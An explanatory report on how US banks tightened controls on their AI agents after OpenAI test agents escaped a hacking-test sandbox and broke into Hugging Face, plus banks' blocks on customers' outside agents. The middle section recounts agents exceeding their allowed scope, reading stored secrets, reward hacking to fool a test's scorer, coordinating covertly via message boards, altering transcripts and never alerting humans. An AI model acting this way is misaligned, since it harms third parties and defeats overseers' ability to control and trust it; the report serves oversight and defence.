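# US banks' controls on their own AI agents after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents

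## What the banks changed, and what their agents do

In the second half of 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks tightened the controls on AI agents they run inside their own systems. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal as well as produce text. Reuters reported the changes on 23 November 2026 in *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards*, based on unnamed banking and industry sources.

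According to those sources, the banks were reacting to events in July, when experimental agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The tighter controls are a precaution. No bank had suffered a similar incident by late November, according to The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), a long retelling of the Reuters story. Crosman (2026) wrote in July, in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, that the intrusion did not affect the financial industry directly but was a warning to banks that were using agents.

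### How an agent works

An AI agent works in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search, a form or a mail system. At each step the model outputs a request to use a tool, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or an outside limit stops it. A chatbot only returns text, so a person has to read a mistake and act on it before anything happens. With an agent, the mistake can become an action, and several later actions may build on it before anyone looks.

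For decades, banks have relied on ordinary software that also acts without a person at every step, but a programmer wrote those steps beforehand. A payment program that rejects malformed account numbers rejects them every time, and an auditor can read the rule. Nobody writes an agent's steps in advance. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, a consultant at Capgemini, which builds agents for banks, calls them "intent driven, as compared to automation driven", meaning the bank sets the aim and the steps can differ from one run to the next. ABA Banking Journal (2025), a trade publication for bankers, instead defines agentic AI (the industry's name for such systems) partly by how little human oversight it works under.

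In a hypothetical example, a mid-sized bank uses an agent to prepare files for small-business loans. A loan officer gives the agent an application number. The agent reads the applicant's customer records, checks which documents are missing, drafts a summary and writes the assembled file to the case system, the software the bank uses to track applications. The officer then decides on the loan. The two features that matter for the controls are that the agent reads confidential data and that it writes to a system other people rely on.

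The loan-file agent needs a credential to open customer records. A credential is a password, key or token that proves identity to a computer system and opens access. A simple password check only tests whether the password is correct, so a loan officer's password would work for the agent too. Before launch, the bank would test the agent with made-up customers in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it away from other systems. The real customer database and case system are production systems, which the bank uses in its daily operations, so a wrong entry there concerns an actual borrower. Each time the agent opens a record or changes a file, the action should be added to an activity record, the stored log of what the agent did. If somebody later finds that a borrower's debts are missing from the file, investigators start with that log, which is much less useful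 if the agent could have edited it.

The loan-file agent is in-house, meaning the bank builds or configures it and runs it inside its own systems. A third-party agent belongs to a customer or an outside company and tries to act in a customer's bank account. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that banks were already trying to contain third-party agents in October.

A bank's in-house AI platform may use models made by other companies. BNY, a large New York bank, signed a multiyear agreement with OpenAI in early 2025 to improve its internal AI platform, Eliza. JPMorgan Chase's platform, LLM Suite, can draw on models from OpenAI and other companies. Both details come from PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, and they help explain why trouble at an AI company would worry a bank. The bank's control is mostly over the tools, credentials and systems available to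 the model.

### What US banks use agents for

The News International reports that all the major US banks use agents in wealth management, payments, transactions and other corporate functions. Detailed cases that name a bank are rarer, and the most concrete one dates from mid-2025.

PYMNTS, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, described two types of agent developed by BNY's AI unit. One looks for vulnerabilities in the company's systems, writes code to patch them and then asks a human manager for approval. The other validates payment instructions. The report used the term "digital employees", some of which have company logins, so people were already comparing agents to staff a year before the Hugging Face break-in. BNY had also denied the agents broad access to companywide information.

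Banks are under pressure to close security holes ever faster. *Bancos estadounidenses crean ‘interruptores de emergencia’ para frenar agentes de IA* (2026), an account of the Reuters story in the Mexican newspaper Tribuna, illustrates this with a software failure at JPMorgan that same week. The patching agent saves time by finding holes and writing the fixes, but a list of a bank's unpatched weaknesses would also be valuable to an intruder. At BNY, a manager had to approve the agent's code before it reached the live system.

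JPMorgan Chase was less far along at that point. In mid-2025 it was working on agents for particular groups of jobs and had not settled how much access to give them, which it meant to decide case by case. In the example from Capgemini, the firm splits know-your-customer checks (establishing who a customer is) and fraud detection among separate agents: one processes documents, another analyses them, a third screens names against sanctions lists and a fourth communicates with the user. Each agent needs some access of its own, so the bank has more credentials to track, and one agent's output becomes another's input.

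Some banks also use AI in decisions about customers. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (June 2026) describes AI use extending from virtual assistants to regulatory monitoring and credit underwriting, which means assessing whether a borrower is likely to repay a loan. That description covers AI in general, though, and much of this use may involve models that score or summarise without taking any action.

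Sound figures on adoption are scarce because the available numbers mostly count something else. The PYMNTS figure of 230,000 for JPMorgan Chase counts employees with access to a chatbot. The same article cites a survey in which two-thirds of finance chiefs at large, highly automated companies were considering agents, against 11% at companies that still relied on manual work. That result doesn't measure use, and the survey was not specifically about banks. Evident Insights' *How to unchain your agent* suggests that how widely banks use agents is a poor guide to how much they let those agents do. It finds that banks still lack a clear framework for how risk changes once a system makes decisions and acts on them, and predicts that they will stick with limited agents until they have one. This is consistent with what BNY allowed its patching agent to do. Quite possibly, every major bank has agents,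 but few of those agents can do anything serious without a person's consent.

### The reported measures

The table shows how many sources the Reuters story cites for most of the measures. The counts for staff credentials and kill switches come from Tribuna, and neither retelling gives a count for the last two rows.

| Measure | What it means | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Agents cannot reach critical systems | Four |
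| Better detection of harmful activity | The bank notices sooner that an agent is doing damage, and stops it | Four |
| Detection of agents using staff credentials | The bank notices when an agent logs in as an employee | Four |
| Kill switches | Staff can quickly disconnect an agent and trace whatever it has started | Four |
| Firmer separation | Agents run apart from the bank's other technology | Two |
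| Identity and access management | Agents join the programme that records who or what may use each system | Two |
| Fewer credentials and permissions | Each agent has fewer keys, and a shorter list of systems and activities open to it | Two |
| Isolated testing | An agent under test cannot reach production systems | Two |
| Time limits | An agent can keep working only for so long | One |
| Passwords and records out of reach | Agents cannot get at stored passwords or at the logs | One |
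| Backup processes | The work goes on by other means if the bank shuts an agent down | One |
| Work limits | Each agent can do only so much, which caps the cost of a failure | No number |
| Checks like those on employees | The bank reviews which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved | No number |

The source counts can't be added together. Reuters first cites four sources familiar with the matter and then attributes further details to "two of the sources" or "one of the sources", so most of the table, and perhaps all of it, may come from the same four people. The broadest statements also tend to have the most support. Four people can easily agree that banks are limiting what agents can reach, because nearly any control would fit that description. Only one person supports the more specific claim about a time limit.

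The list combines measures from what Reuters calls "a number of" banks, and one of them may have adopted two of these measures while another adopted ten. Such differences are likely, judging by the only bank to have commented on the general state of agent controls. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase wrote that many practices for governing agents are still in their early stages and that firms do not apply them uniformly.

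The story doesn't name any bank that has taken these steps, and there is no published policy that an outsider could check the list against. Banks have an ordinary reason for silence, because a detailed account of their security controls would help an attacker. But without more detail, readers can't tell which controls are in daily use and which are only planned. It is also unclear how many of the four sources work at a bank, since "industry" could include companies that sell AI or security products.

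The other accounts add wording and detail but no independent confirmation, because they are all based on the same Reuters text. They also introduce errors. *US banks tighten restrictions on AI agents over security concerns* (Attal, 2026), a version for the Syrian state news agency, gives a different surname for Naresh Raheja, the outside expert named by Reuters. Raheja formerly worked at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal agency that supervises national banks. Both versions report his point that agents can show behaviour in use that testing did not reveal, so banks are putting more effort into monitoring them after launch.

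### Old controls and new ones

The News International reports that some of the access controls on the list existed before July, and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. These include the separation of agents from passwords, activity records and security controls. BNY was already restricting its agents' access in 2025. JPMorganChase's *Securing agentic AI*, which was online before July 2026, calls for controls that operate at the moment an agent acts, safeguards in proportion to what the agent can do, and complete records that reveal any tampering. The Daily Record (2026) reported that by June supervisors were asking lenders to show what limits they had placed on the data that AI models could reach, and were taking an interest in kill switches.

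Identity and access management programmes are a standard part of running a bank, and Reuters calls them "existing", but they now cover agents too. The loan-file agent would have its own entry, listing read access to customer records and write access to the case system. Before, it might have run on a general-purpose account that nobody reviewed.

The measures most likely to be new are the detection of agents that use an employee's credentials, the kill switches and the backup processes. The two fullest retellings disagree about how far the banks have got with them. Tribuna says banks are developing the detection methods and putting kill switches in place. The News International says they are "studying" the detection problem, "reviewing" kill switches and "testing" backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. The News International's version deserves more trust,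 because elsewhere it follows Reuters' English almost word for word, while Tribuna translates and condenses. If it is right, these measures were still partly plans in late November. Many banks would have been starting without kill switches, going by the title of American Banker's June article, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. That figure covers AI models in general, so the share of banks without kill switches for their agents could be higher or lower.

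The July events therefore seem to have sped up the banks' controls more than they prompted them. Reuters presents the scrutiny of in-house agents as a reaction to the OpenAI incidents, but the same passage describes banks as already cracking down on how those agents function. One Reuters source said the break-in discouraged banks from adopting the latest models and led them to tighten limits on credentials, activities and systems. This is one person's account of cause and effect, though the timing supports it. By September, the trade press had moved from warning about the risk to covering preparations for it. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) described agents that had become more collaborative, creative and fast.

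The clearest direct consequence of the July incidents is that several large and mid-sized banks set up internal teams to study how the OpenAI models got past their restrictions, look for similar weaknesses in the bank's own systems and recommend further protections. The News International describes these tasks but reports no findings. At the invented bank, such a team would check whether the test copy of the loan-file agent can reach the real customer database, and whether a loan officer's saved password is in a folder the agent can read. It would also have to trace how the agents at OpenAI got out of their sandbox, because the people who build a sandbox can overlook a way out.

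## How OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a sandbox to measure how well its models could hack. It overlooked that the agents could get out through the server that supplied them with software packages. Most of the public detail comes from two reports of 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), analyses the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

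### The test and its conditions

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a specified vulnerability, a flaw an attacker could use, and has to turn it into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving a "flag", data that the software protects. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model to find the upper limit of the model's abilities and choose safeguards to match.

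A model that refuses to hack would score badly however skilled it was, so OpenAI reduced the safeguards. It switched off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial products. The agents also ran without the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in those products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not cover these tests.

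The main model of the two involved was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model, running with reduced safeguards. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that it would be released to customers. A week later, OpenAI clarified that the model was a prototype for internal use only.

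These conditions differ from those at a bank, which normally buys a commercial model with its safeguards on and doesn't ask it to break into anything. After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran these experiments itself and called some of them preliminary. Even after a hundredfold drop, a company that runs thousands of agents could still have some that compromise infrastructure.

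### From a message board to Hugging Face

In May, an agent stuck on a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through the package server, and other agents soon began leaving notes for one another there. Some agents reached the internet that month. In late June, staff traced an alert to the hacking test but let the test run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It rebuilt the server, which erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, though another team had noticed some of the communication in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

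The new round of testing involved tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They also started new message boards there. The main one began that evening, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents developed conventions for asking others to wait or vetoing a plan. The cooperation was often clumsy. Some agents ignored requests to pause, and one proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

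The agents reached Hugging Face in stages. On 9 July they took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, an agent exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers processed uploaded datasets and obtained credentials for its production systems. Hundreds of agents stopped working on other projects to join in.

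That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on a Hugging Face server. They eventually did so on 41 production "workers", the machines that process datasets. According to OpenAI, they went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system.

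Defenders may not have ended the attack on their own. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that day all eleven main coordinators that the outside analysis identified had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because so many agents were unlikely to exhaust their budgets at once. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

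### How the companies found the link

In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system but could not identify the model behind it. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. It reported the incident to law enforcement. Its own AI tools helped detect the intrusion and analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Safeguards on commercial models blocked analysis of the attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) on its own machines.

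On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring alerted staff to unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server, which they traced to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its own response. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

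A separate intrusion, into OpenAI's own systems, had triggered the alert. On 19 July, agents broke out of their sandbox and gained administrator control of a research cluster. In another run that day, agents based on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package server. Agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

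Much of this happened after the alert. According to OpenAI's report, the alert came at 12:03 UTC, agents were reading the stored secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, and says these events played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. They may be a closer parallel to a bank's situation than the break-in is, because the agents were moving through the systems of the company that ran them.

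The effects on other organisations were small. In its July updates, OpenAI said the models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also found that models had entered a few such accounts in other tests. Modal confirmed that its platform remained secure, although the agents had controlled one customer's application on it.

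### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI gave the first explanation on 21 July, saying that the models broke in to get the answers to the test. This was still the common view when Fortune (2026) reviewed the evidence on 29 July. Fortune cited a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent had been exploring what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune went further, concluding that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

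The agents' written reasoning contradicts that conclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often noted that Hugging Face was off limits but carried on. One wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then justified continuing by saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part. None alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

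The outside investigation also revised the account of the agents' motive. Most of the agents had already worked out their flags from public information, without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the intended vulnerability to get the flag. On an impossible task, no honest solution could pass that check. The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, the program that marks the test, and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold material showing how the scorer worked.

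About 60% of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour gave their main purpose as understanding or getting at the scorer. About 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These percentages are rough because an AI model sorted the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The two aims also overlapped, since a record of an earlier attempt could show how the scorer worked. OpenAI's August summary calls looking up solutions a primary driver but also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. According to the summary, OpenAI's version of the test never included the second check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had, and the break-in did nothing for their scores.

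Both aims are forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as its designers intended. During training, a model receives a reward, in effect a score, when its result passes a check. Training makes whatever behaviour earned the reward more likely, so the model learns to cheat if cheating passes the check. In an old example from OpenAI, a model playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the course.

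OpenAI found a more serious case in the training of the models involved in the break-in. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test setup to access the original, copied it and received the reward. This kind of cheating became more common as training went on.

Impossible tasks strongly encouraged the agents to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. An agent trained to persist had no easy way to give up on such a task. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to end up on the message board.

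Reward hacking explains the start of the attack better than it explains what many agents did later. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help the others. OpenAI's explanation is that agents also took on goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" to the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission and ran the code, although it had no good reason to trust the message, since any agent could post there.

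### The limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with a copy of the main message board. They estimate that these records cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had closed off access to it.

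OpenAI had the right to redact anything not already public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some decisions about wording and redactions.

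The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The team caught it making mistakes and accepting the agents' point of view too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The message count is still fairly reliable because it comes from the copy of the board.

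OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the quality of its safeguards and response. The public account of the warning signs in May and of the 19 July intrusion therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements. CrowdStrike, a security company that advised OpenAI during the investigation, helped validate its key findings.

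## Customers' agents and the banks' own agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. The public dispute at US banks in October 2026 was instead about agents that belong to customers or outside companies and log in to customers' accounts. People call both kinds "rogue agents," but a bank needs different controls for each.

### Telling them apart

A bank runs its in-house agents, issues their credentials and answers to customers and supervisors for any losses they cause. A third-party agent runs on a customer's device or an outside company's servers and acts on the customer's authority, often with the customer's password. Nobody has settled who pays for a third-party agent's mistakes.

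An agent that uses a customer's password is a third-party agent, because all of its access comes from the customer. But the bank's systems may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, said in June 2026 that he had built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that Truist's systems would flag their activity as anyone's but his, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

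An agent that a bank builds on a model bought from another company is still the bank's own agent. For example, Deloitte reports that Wells Fargo is developing custom agents with Google's Agentspace. A customer who lost money because of one of these agents would complain to Wells Fargo, which might then have a claim against Google under their contract.

A coding assistant may run commands under a bank programmer's own log-in. It is an in-house agent if the bank approved and configured it. The bank may not know about an assistant that the programmer installed privately, but for purposes of control that assistant belongs with the in-house agents too, because its access still comes from the bank through the employee and the bank would have to answer for any damage. Such assistants are one reason banks want to detect agents that use staff credentials.

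AI companies also sell finished agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a set for the world's largest banks in May, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei shared a stage for the first time*. A bank that installs such an agent on its own systems has an in-house agent, even if it wrote none of the instructions. If the seller runs the agent on its own servers, the bank still supplies the access when it lets the agent connect. In that case, the source of the access is the best guide to whether the agent is the bank's or a customer's. A bank can set narrow permissions for an agent to which it issues credentials, whereas an agent with a customer's password can do whatever the customer can.

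### The October restrictions

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can send emails and book travel. Users can also link it to their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that connects apps to banks, to get guidance on their balances and investments. Within weeks, several large financial firms announced limits on outside agents.

The table combines the firms' own statements with three reports: *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026), and the Axios report by Mills. The last column mostly concerns open banking, in which a customer tells the bank to share account data with an outside app, which can then read the data but not move money.

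| Firm | Public since | Agents logging in as customers | Agents moving money | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | Blocks those it detects | Does not allow it | Data sharing through open-banking providers |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Accounts differ | Does not allow it for now | Read-only data sharing |
| Charles Schwab | 15 October | Blocks them | Does not allow it | Balances, research and some trading, through channels it controls |
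| Citigroup | By 19 October | Does not allow it | Does not allow it | Read-only sharing with certain open-banking providers |
| Morgan Stanley | 22 October | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Covered by the same block | Not reported |
| Wells Fargo | No announcement | Accounts differ | Not reported | Not reported |

Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, announced the bank's policy on a call with investors: "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in." The words "just any" suggest that the bank could still approve some agents later, and Albu reports that the block on outside agents will last until JPMorgan's own protective tools are ready. A spokesperson told Hong (*'You don't want rogue agents'*, 2026) that the bank stops agents that get in by obtaining customers' credentials but supports data sharing that customers have authorised. Cohen reports that the block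 currently applies to retail customers. Ward pointed out that companies already let software move money from their accounts within set limits, through direct, logged connections to the bank.

Schwab, a brokerage, has given the most detail. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said in late October that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. Schwab is testing a way for approved AI models to connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. Schwab decides what connected models can access. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a pilot that started with one model, with more clients and models to follow. Some of Schwab's clients already trade through AI models, but Wurster said letting the models move money would create "too much risk there to the client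 and to the firm".

The press accounts differ most on Wells Fargo. Mills lists it among banks "racing to contain agent risks" but leaves it out when naming those that restrict access. *Major Banks Restrict AI Agents Amid Fears of Unauthorized Transactions* (Chastain, 2026), a retelling published the same day, includes it among the banks that restrict agents. Without a statement from Wells Fargo, Mills's more cautious wording in Axios is safer to rely on.

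Reports differ slightly on how Bank of America restricts outside agents. Albu writes that it limits agents' access to deposits, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) also lists it among four firms that turn away an agent using a customer's log-in. According to both, an outside agent can't move money there on its own.

### Agents already inside accounts

The Axios report came out on 22 October, after most of these announcements. According to Mills' unnamed sources, major banks were finding outside agents operating in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and a password, although most banks' rules require a person to log in. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some had tried to take actions that appeared independent of the customer's instructions. Banks were rewriting their terms of service in response.

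The claim that agents were in the accounts is plausible. In a survey by Darwinium, a company that sells fraud-prevention software, 55% of fraud and risk leaders had seen legitimate agent activity connected with customers' accounts, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions (2026). Agents were also trying to get in, according to Wurster's numbers, though he played down the scale and said that few clients wanted to hand over their credentials.

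The claim that agents acted independently has weaker support. Mills' sources said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity. A bank can see that an agent requested a transfer, for example, but not what the customer told the agent to do. An unexpected transfer might come from a faulty agent, a vague instruction or a customer who wanted it. The report gives no count of such cases and no example of a customer who lost money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents accessing its platforms, so its block was a precaution.

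The word "unauthorised" is also confusing because Mills uses it for access the bank has not allowed, while payments law uses it for transfers the customer has not allowed. An agent can therefore break a bank's rules and still make a payment that is legally authorised. *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, cites a person in the banking industry as saying that a bank can't treat a transaction as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials.

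### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer generally loses no more than $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the theft. After that, the limit rises to $500. If the customer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, their liability for later transfers can be unlimited.

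These limits don't apply if the customer gave the password to whoever made the transfer, unless the customer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. The official commentary on Regulation E makes the customer fully liable even when a family member or co-worker with that access goes beyond what the customer allowed. Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a $180 electricity bill and it pays $1,800. If the law treats the agent like the co-worker, the bank owes the customer nothing for the extra $1,620. The customer would have to recover it from the electricity company or perhaps from the agent's maker.

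The commentary does count a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal used fraud to get the password from the customer, so the limits apply. It is uncertain whether they apply if a criminal instead tricks the agent into sending the money, because the customer gave the agent the password willingly and the criminal never had it. It is also uncertain whether an agent's transfer counts as the customer's own act or as an act of the company behind the agent, because Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", which means a human being or an organisation.

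As of October 2026, US officials still thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable, according to Albu. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June the Democratic congressman Bill Foster questioned whether there was enough legal certainty for payments that go wrong because of an agent. JPMorgan's head of merchant services told an industry conference that it wasn't clear who would have to put right an agent's mistaken purchase, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

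Fraud specialists don't agree either on who is responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In the Darwinium survey, 39% held the AI provider responsible, and the rest were divided. Robinhood, a brokerage that has let customers connect outside agents since May, puts all the risk of an agent's orders on the customer in its terms, but it keeps the agent's money in a separate account and offers spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) had warned that existing procedures for disputed payments might leave consumers to bear agents' losses.

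A different law covers access to data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to electronic information about their accounts, under rules set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In October 2024, the Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share this information with apps their customers had authorised. A year later, a federal court in Kentucky stopped the Bureau from enforcing the rule while the Bureau reconsidered it. Neither Albu nor Hong mentions a federal duty to share data in their accounts of October 2026. In any case, Section 1033 is about information, so it would not give an agent a right to send payments.

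### Security or deposits?

The banks say they block outside agents mainly because of security, uncertainty over liability, and the principle that a person should approve money leaving an account. Their security concern is partly about criminals using agents. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance research note on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and steal more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. Blocking Muse would not have stopped that campaign, because it didn't depend on customers giving agents their passwords. But if agents routinely logged in as customers, a bank would find it harder to spot a criminal's agent.

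Bank of America says it will keep its restriction while it works out who is responsible for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve them. According to 金融界's *划清界限* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, Wurster similarly said that neither the financial firm nor the customer controls an outside agent and that nobody knows who would be responsible if something went wrong. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026) adds that he considers financial decisions without human approval too risky.

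The rival explanation is that banks want to keep cheap deposits. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, and Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warning that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. Moving $10,000 would raise a household's interest from $10 a year to at least $330. Most people don't look for a better rate, but an agent could do it for them every day.

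JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold about $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on all of these deposits would cost the banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. That is a worst case, because some of the deposits belong to businesses and even a household with a very good agent has to keep enough in checking to pay its bills. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, also expects technical hurdles and customers' inertia to prevent a mass withdrawal any time soon.

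The worry about deposits predates Muse. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) described AI tools that could move deposits between banks according to a customer's criteria, including the interest rate. In August 2026, Pizzolato asked in *Do AI agents create disintermediation risk for banks?* whether agents would come between banks and their customers. There is also a precedent from before the internet. According to Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, Merrill Lynch's Cash Management Account took more than $200 billion in low-cost deposits from banks within five years, because the law capped the interest banks could pay. Banks recovered after a 1982 law let them offer market rates.

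Two facts support the deposit explanation. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-paying products. JPMorgan is also building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' cash for them, according to PYMNTS. This suggests that JPMorgan sees demand for such a service and wants to provide it itself.

But companies with no deposits to protect have also restricted agents. According to 金融界, Delta no longer lets customers book flights through agents, Yelp opens its service only to agent companies that pay, and Amazon accused Muse of breaking its rules. Those companies may have commercial reasons too, since an agent that compares prices makes it easier for customers to leave any seller. Schwab allows clients' AI models to trade through approved channels but refuses transfers. A model that can trade can probably put idle cash into a fund that pays interest,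 so Schwab's policy is harder to explain by a wish to protect deposits alone.

Security and liability concerns are probably enough to explain a temporary block, even at a bank with no idle deposits to lose. The wish to keep idle deposits may matter more for how long the block lasts. If agents become easy to identify and the law settles who pays for their mistakes, banks will find it harder to justify on security grounds a continued refusal to let customers use agents for transfers.

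### What agent companies offer in reply

Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still help with money if more banks blocked it. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Poppy covers how a personal agent identifies itself to a company, gets the customer's permission and carries out the task. A bank could then tell an agent using Poppy from the customer and decide what to let the agent do.

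This addresses part of what banks say they need. Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, said on the same panel as Ward that a bank should confirm that the right person is involved, that the right agent is acting for that person, that the agent has permission, and that the person meant it to do what it did. A standard like Poppy could help a lot with identity and permission, but it is less clear how it would prove what the customer meant. A dishonest agent could also still log in with a password and not identify itself.

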